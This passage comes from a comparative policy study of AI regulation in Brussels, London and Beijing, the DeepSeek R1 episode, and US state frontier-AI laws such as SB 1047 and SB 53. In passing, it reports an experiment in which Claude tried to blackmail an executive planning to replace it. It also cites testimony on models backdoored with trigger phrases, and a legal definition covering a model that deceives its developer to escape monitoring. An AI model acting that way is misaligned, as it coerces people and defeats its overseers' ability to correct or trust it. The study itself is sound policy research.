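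The EU postponed the part of the Act that the Commission had designed before ChatGPT, but kept to its timetable for the part that negotiators added afterwards. Practical constraints seem to explain this better than lobbying alone, since the companies under the model rules are among the richest in the world. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards and on authorities in 27 countries. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had notified the Commission of their contact point for market supervision. The model rules depend on one office in Brussels and a fairly small number of companies.

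The AI Office is thinly staffed for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that its model evaluation unit had 36 people. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates its first formal requests to developers to 24 August. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

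Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of one of these incidents, the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, from a company blog post. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, argues more generally that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU has little capacity to check figures such as computing power or test results. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict enforcement, but the problem is real. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to say whether the Commission will go beyond asking questions.

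### London: an institute without a law

The British government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out and a week after the open letter asking for a pause. The white paper set out five principles, including fairness and accountability, and told existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It proposed no new law. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this "pro-innovation" strategy to 2022. The strategy aimed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

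In April 2023, weeks after the white paper, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, which the paper had barely covered. In May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that urged a slowdown in the race to build what he called "God-like AI".

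The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to voluntary government testing of new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.

When the chair of a UK Parliament committee asked whether policy had moved towards "safety first" since the white paper, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, agreed that it had. He conceded that the paper's tone, though not its content, had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety".

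Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, offers an explanation based on ideas. The public release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 spread fears of an "existential" threat, and policymakers came to see AI as a crisis for humanity. Cheung finds that the UK changed its approach in response to that framing. She also argues that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power, which can reduce or worsen the harms of technology. Hogarth's move from essayist to chair of the taskforce fits this account well, since he brought the language of threat into government.

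The British government changed its spending, diplomacy and vocabulary on AI, but it still refused to legislate. In May 2024, Sunak said "we are not legislating" because of the danger of stifling innovators (Computing, 2024). Before the summit, he had argued that nobody could write sensible laws about something the government did not yet understand, and the institute was supposed to provide that understanding. The crisis frame may therefore have helped to delay a law by justifying a body that would study the problem first. Factors other than ideas may also have contributed to the changes. Britain had left the EU and was looking for a subject on which it could lead, and Sunak had a personal interest in technology.

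### The bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. According to UKTN (2024), Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had wanted a statutory code requiring developers to share safety test data with the government and the institute. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's plans for new laws, weakened the manifesto promise to a pledge to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as ThePrint reported.

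The British government introduced no AI bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed one, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained bills on cybersecurity, health data and digital identity, but none on AI (Jones, 2026). That September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

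The institute grew, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the team had always concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and other parts of the department would handle bias and discrimination. The American institute changed its name and emphasis in much the same way four months later, after a change of president. Britain's governing party had been in office for seven months when it made the change, and had not campaigned on it.

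The British institute has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to its own page, AISI. The US institute had $10 million in the 2024 budget. According to the annual report of the science department, DSIT, the British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it, almost two years' funding at the earlier rate, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

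The institute has also survived the change of governing party in 2024 and the breakup of the science department in July 2026 by Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister. The consultancy Verdantix reported in *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) that the institute moved to a new taskforce that answers directly to Burnham. Judged by continued staff and money, it is one of the most successful products of the ChatGPT period anywhere, though it has no statutory basis.

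The lack of a statute matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, notes that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including that companies have no duty to report incidents and that no one has the power to halt a deployment.

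Twelve days later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. He promised to pass a cybersecurity bill covering essential services and data centres, but announced no bill on frontier models.

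### Beijing: rules from a regulator with powers

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build equivalents. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023. On 11 April, less than twenty weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI for public comment. The final version, the CAC's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), appeared on 13 July in the names of seven government bodies, including the police and education ministries and the broadcasting regulator, and took effect on 15 August.

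The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that threatens state power or national unity. They must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, and take steps to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy. When a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the CAC.

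China's draft rules on generative AI would have required output to be true and accurate, and given providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy, sets no retraining deadline and exempts research that companies do not offer to the public. TAG Alliances (2023), a network of law firms, called the result "softer and more business/innovation friendly". Chinese officials had evidently worried about holding back their own companies, as French and German officials did that November.

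No legislature had to vote on the measures, because Chinese ministries and regulators can issue binding rules under laws already in force. Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, bases the measures on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, among others. The authorities could also use the penalties in those laws.

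The CAC also had recent rules it could extend, while officials elsewhere were arguing about whether technology like ChatGPT needed rules at all. Since March 2022 its rules on recommendation algorithms had required some companies to file details of their systems, and the 2023 measures extended that filing system to chatbots. The CAC and two ministries had also issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, which already covered chatbots that imitate human conversation and required labels on their output. Those rules are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

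Moving this quickly limited the measures' scope. They deal mainly with what a chatbot may tell the public, which is the subject the CAC exists to control. They set no threshold of computing power and do not require tests of whether a model could help with weapons or lead to a loss of human control, although some of the standards China has issued since touch on such risks. The EU came to see ChatGPT as exposing a gap in product regulation, and the UK came to see it as a possible threat to humanity, while the CAC treated it as a new kind of publisher.

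The measures have lasted despite the word "interim" in their title. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered under them, and in September 2025 a further rule on labelling AI content took effect.

### How much the comparison can bear

The three governments differed in much more than how prepared they were, and China's political system could also explain its speed. Italy's case helps to separate these explanations. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority needed no new vote because it acted under the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data. So a democratic regulator with existing powers acted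 even faster than the CAC and, like the CAC, addressed the part of the problem that its law already covered.

Basing a rule on existing legal powers does not ensure that it will last. The reporting requirement Biden imposed on AI developers also rested on an old statute, and the next president cancelled it. The CAC does not face such a change of government. In the EU, the Council and Parliament would both have to approve a new regulation to remove the AI Act's model rules.

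That difficulty matters when enthusiasm fades. In Brussels, the serious complaints about cost gained ground after the Act had passed, and they delayed one part of it. In London, they arrived before the government had published its promised bill, so there was no text to amend and no start date to defend. The British case also shows that institutional friction cannot always explain inaction. Labour had a manifesto commitment and a majority of more than 150 seats, so few legislatures could have passed a bill more easily, but ministers did not want one enough.

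The EU has legal power over frontier models but only 36 people to evaluate them, while the UK has more than 100 technical staff and no power to compel a company to hand over a model. Alarm seems to help a government hire staff or pass a law, but not both at once.

| Entry | Brussels | London | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | The same, with GPT-4 in March 2023 | The same, through Chinese equivalents |
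| Attention | Surge in talk of AI in the European Parliament | Talk of "existential" threat in spring 2023 | Baidu and Alibaba present rival chatbots, March and April 2023 |
| Agenda | Parliament writes rules on foundation models into a bill from 2021 | Sunak meets the heads of AI companies and calls a summit | CAC publishes draft rules, April 2023 |
| Decision | AI Act, in force August 2024; model duties from August 2025 | Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute, November 2023; no statute | Interim Measures, in force August 2023 |
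| What remained | Model duties on schedule, enforceable since August 2026; high-risk rules delayed to 2027 and 2028 | The institute, renamed and with more money; voluntary testing; no AI bill | The measures, with a filing system and a later labelling rule |

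## DeepSeek R1 and the language of a race, 2025

ChatGPT led governments to ask what rules AI companies should follow. In January 2025, the Chinese model R1 drew a similar burst of attention, but the questions that followed were mostly about whether officials should use Chinese AI and how the United States could stay ahead of China. The release led to binding rules, though few of them concerned safety in the sense used in the 2023 debates.

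### A cheap model and a record fall

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering, and it roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI model of the same kind, on mathematics and science tests. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained model and run it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, but this left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted the figure. An outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million.

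DeepSeek had published that figure on 27 December 2024, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after download figures and outside analyses had circulated. On 27 January, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company on Wall Street, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. So far they have been wrong, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

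Electronic Specifier's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google trends* reports that DeepSeek's worldwide Google Trends score rose fiftyfold in the week to 27 January. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, counted about 70,000 news mentions of DeepSeek for a media-monitoring company, more than 63,000 of them on 26 January alone. The daily split looks doubtful, even if the total is about right, because 26 January was a Sunday, the day before Nvidia's share price fell.

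The interest did not last. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak of the five, then fell to a low, flat level and stayed there. The study followed academics and groups interested in AI on one social network, so it is weak evidence about the wider public, but the pattern is what Downs would have predicted.

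R1 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT does in two respects. It had obvious losers, the owners of Nvidia shares, and no American company had chosen its release date. The future harm it seemed to reveal was the loss of America's lead in AI.

### Bans on official devices

Italy's data protection authority, which had briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, acted first. It ordered a nationwide block on 28 January, eight days after the release, according to Fortune (2025). Other governments mostly restricted use by their own employees. The table draws on Fortune, a list of national responses that Reuters compiled for Insurance Journal (2026), and, for the American states, GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*.

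| Government | Action | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Blocked the app over personal data | 28 January 2025 | Binding; a separate consumer case ended with binding commitments |
| Taiwan | Banned it in government departments | Early February 2025 | Binding |
| Australia | Banned it on government systems | 4 February 2025 | Binding |
| South Korea | Ministries blocked it; new downloads stopped | February 2025 | Downloads resumed in late April |
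| New York, North Carolina, Texas, Virginia | Banned it on state devices | By mid-February 2025 | Binding |
| Germany | A data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app | June 2025 | A request |
| Czech Republic | Banned it in public administration | July 2025 | Binding |
| Netherlands | Banned civil servants from using the app | Reported July 2025 | Binding |

India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which suggests that it was worried about sending confidential documents to any outside service, wherever it was based. Most other institutions that restricted DeepSeek were worried about China. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' data on servers there.

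That concern justifies banning the app more clearly than banning the model. An agency that downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek. Taboga raises this as a problem for any ban based on who made a model. There is still an argument for a wider ban, because a model could have hidden behavior. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in June 2025 that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger phrase, and that checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team about a month. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the technical point does not depend on that.

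### What Congress passed and what it left in committee

On 7 February, eighteen days after the release, members of Congress from both parties introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). They could move quickly because they had a precedent in the ban on TikTok on federal devices, which President Biden signed in December 2022. GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* pointed out that the bill would work in much the same way. It was still in committee in mid-2026. In late January, Senator Hawley had proposed a much broader bill that would have cut off most American trade and research ties with China in AI, and it did not advance either. On 25 June, members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI made by companies in China and other hostile states. Congress had not passed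 it by August 2026.

The bans that did become law were in the annual defence authorisation act. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI lawmaking since ChatGPT has taken place there. An earlier defence act had kept the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE out of government systems, a precedent that LawAI cites. The act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, has two sections on DeepSeek. One orders its removal from the intelligence agencies' systems. The other bans it at the Pentagon, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use it either.

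Lawyers and researchers disagree about how far the Pentagon ban extends. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describe it as covering AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. Kraus reads it as banning DeepSeek and companies linked to High-Flyer outright, but requiring the defence secretary only to consider restricting others. The definition in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, seems to support Kraus.

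The Department of Homeland Security later issued a notice ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and other companies' services that use its models. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reported the notice on 19 October 2026, and TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dated the underlying order to late July. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private use remains legal. By then another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released Kimi K3, a model much closer to the 2026 frontier, but the order targeted DeepSeek, which had caused the alarm of early 2025.

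Chip exports were more contentious. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both opponents and supporters of that policy cited R1 as evidence. Opponents could say that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips, so the controls needed to be tighter. Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location to make smuggling easier to detect. The December 2025 defence act did not include it. The administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and relented in July, and Kraus calls its later efforts to approve sales of powerful chips a notable exception to the general decoupling from China.

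Who bears the cost of each measure explains much of this. A ban on DeepSeek in government offices hurts a Chinese company with no American constituency, while tighter chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales. The main exception is the part of the defence act that limits American investment in Chinese AI, because its costs fall on American investors, but that programme already existed under an order Biden issued in 2023.

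### The race before R1

R1 may have changed the policy image of AI from a hazard to a race with China, and American officials talked about AI that way. On the day of the market fall, President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Parkin found several American outlets using the phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* (2025) warned that such metaphors can shape how people understand a technology before anyone has checked the claims about it. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration called its July plan for AI *Winning the Race*.

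But the image of an AI race was much older than R1. The federal documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied cited technical advances and rivals' moves far more often than harm or protest. Suter and colleagues found that members of Congress stressed defence in their speeches on AI long before R1. The chip controls date from 2022. In June 2023, when alarm about AI safety was supposedly at its height, the chairman of the House Science Committee opened a hearing with China's lead in AI papers. Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wrote about an "AI arms race" in the *Boston Globe* the same year.

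The dates in January 2025 also make it hard to credit R1 with the change in American policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released the model. On 21 January he announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, and on 23 January he signed the order on American "dominance" in AI. Share prices began to fall the next day. The election had already brought in people who preferred to describe AI as a race, and R1 gave them a widely known example, roughly as the CAT scanner did for medical costs.

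Only the laws and orders that name DeepSeek can fairly be credited to R1, since they would make no sense without the release. The investment limits reflect the older trend. Biden's 2023 orders on investment and AI safety both led to rules that set thresholds by computing power. The safety order's reporting duty, whose threshold was presented as protection against dangerous models, lapsed. The investment rules, whose threshold was presented as protection against China, stayed in force, and Congress gave them a statutory basis and authorised $150 million a year for two years.

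The public did not follow officials very far. Americans' concern about AI, as Pew measured it, barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

### The select committee hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, opened it by saying "We are in a new Cold War". The transcript, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), contains many similar statements. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group concerned with advanced AI, told members that DeepSeek "absolutely is our Sputnik moment".

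Yet four of the fourteen members who spoke, two from each party, also asked about people losing control of AI. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and writes its own rules. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that advanced AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

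The witnesses reconciled the two ideas in different ways. Beall said there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time" to prepare for AI far more capable than people. He wanted a classified programme to test models for loss of control, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Clark argued that America had to win the race and also get safety right. He saw no trade-off between them, since carmakers sell more cars by making them safer. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, doubted this and asked whether too much attention to safety could slow progress. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, replied "Absolutely".

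Clark's answer mattered most for policy, but it did not include mandatory outside checks. When Ro Khanna of California asked whether some high-risk AI should face them, Clark thought it was too early because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. Although his company was known for its concern about safety and members at the hearing were openly frightened, Clark asked for stronger chip controls and more money for voluntary testing at CAISI.

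The race image also changed where members saw the danger. Krishnamoorthi moved directly from the rogue machines in *The Matrix* to China's push for advanced AI. Clark said of the blackmail experiment, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, although China had signed the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic harm in 2023. Tokuda's question was the clearest exception, but she ran out of time and had to request written answers.

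*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described the hearing as "more grounded" than the alarm of spring 2023 and suggested the change might last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work. The article also noted a strong reason for doubt, as Congress was then considering a ten-year halt to state AI laws.

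The legislation that followed favoured the race side. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act that same day, while Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act was still in preparation. The DeepSeek bans became law within six months. The same defence act also addressed concern about control by setting up a committee of senior Pentagon officials that must forecast advanced AI, including AGI, and plan for its risks. But the Pentagon's strategy, which Kraus quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

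Beall's proposal for a dialogue fared better than one might have expected. In the week Washington announced the civilian ban on DeepSeek, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the United States and China had made some progress on AI governance, including an American proposal for a system for notifying each other of security incidents.

| Entry | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|
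| Event | DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025; Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value on 27 January |
| Attention | Google Trends score up fiftyfold in a week; on Bluesky, a tall peak and then a low, flat level |
| Agenda | Bills on DeepSeek and on ties with China from late January; select committee hearing on 25 June, with loss of control raised alongside competition |
| Decision | Bans on official use in several countries and US states in 2025; Pentagon and intelligence bans in the defence act of December 2025; civilian agency ban announced in October 2026 |
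| What remained | The federal bans and a statutory limit on investment in Chinese AI. The broader bills on Chinese AI had not passed by August 2026, chip policy moved both ways, and no general safety duty followed |

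## State legislatures from SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

Congress banned DeepSeek from some government systems in 2025 but placed no safety duty on American developers of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois did, in laws passed between September 2025 and July 2026. All three laws were influenced by SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have required

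State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when no particular accident was in the news. He wanted to act before one happened, arguing that California should not wait for harm and then regret it. "Let's just get out ahead of it," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and more than $100 million of computing. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol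 that an outsider could check. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. After Wiener accepted some of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms and some California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Companies that publish their model weights objected in particular that its duties extended to copies other people had modified, though the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

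Both chambers of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins. The Senate first approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. In August Wiener amended the bill on industry advice, removing a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it again 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would have applied strict standards to trivial uses of a large one. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce,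 thanked him for protecting innovation. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto a forfeited opportunity in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold is reasonable, but it explains little about his veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His veto message opens with the fact that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, which may better explain his decision.

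### What SB 53 kept

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop rules for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's three leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessment.

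Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, the least controversial parts of SB 1047. In July, a few weeks after the report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cites the experts' report in its opening findings. The sequence of drafts is good evidence that the report shaped the law, and there is no comparable evidence for any model release. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025), Wiener tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

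| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
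| Release | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Safety plan | Contents largely set by the state | Each large developer writes, publishes and must follow its own |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Dropped |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | Dropped; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
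| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
| Regulator | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None; a state department recommends updates each year |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train such models | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent, if a breach caused harm or an imminent threat; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
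| Public computing cluster | Planned, subject to funding | Planned, subject to funding |

The biggest loss from SB 1047 was its ban on releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 lets a company release any model if it publishes the required documents and follows its own plan, so a plan with few commitments places few limits on the company. SB 53 is stricter in some respects. It fines developers for failing to publish the documents or for misleading the public even when nobody is hurt, whereas SB 1047's large percentage fines depended on harm or imminent danger. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which SB 1047 did not.

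The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 1047 counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 counts stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. That counts without an injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI system broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, its developer might therefore not have to report it.

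Some industry groups opposed even this version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law largely required what the leading companies already did voluntarily, and companies have less reason to fight a rule that mainly binds their laxer competitors.

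### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers. Like SB 1047, the act would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

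Illinois revived the audit requirement from SB 1047 when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent organisations to assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety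 Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, describes the bill's framework as voluntary. Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to exist.

McNerney's office also traces SB 813 to the experts' 2025 report. SB 53 had adopted the experts' ideas on disclosure but not mandatory outside assessment, and SB 813 included part of what SB 53 left out.

### Which steps followed an alarm

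On 12 September 2024 OpenAI published o1-preview, its first model to reach "medium" on the company's scale of risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Bengio argued that this made a law like SB 1047 more urgent. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and the release had no visible effect on his decision.

The signing of SB 53 had more to do with the legislative calendar. California's governor must act on many bills every September, and the law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 on AI alone that the legislature sent him in 2024. New York's signing came about a week after a political event, President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws.

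The role of focusing events is harder to judge in Illinois. Legislators there were working on SB 315 in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and alarm about such models may well have helped the bill. But the bill's text followed New York's and California's. The legislative session was due to end on 31 May, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July came too late to shape the bill.

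Newsom tied the September 2026 laws to events. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes him on "concerns raised in recent incidents". But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the Senate had passed the auditor bill, 31 to 7, before a committee hearing on 1 July. The June draft would have set up a seven-member state commission to write standards for auditors. The incidents may have made the bill easier to sign, but they did not produce the proposal.

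Newsom's next step has the clearest link to an alarm. In mid-September, while Washington was dealing with the same incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. On 18 November his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Because Newsom acted by executive order, his successor can revoke the order by signing another one after he leaves office in January 2027.

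As Kingdon would have expected, the alarming incidents of 2026 quickly led to an order, while the statutes came from drafts already in progress.

### Counting state bills

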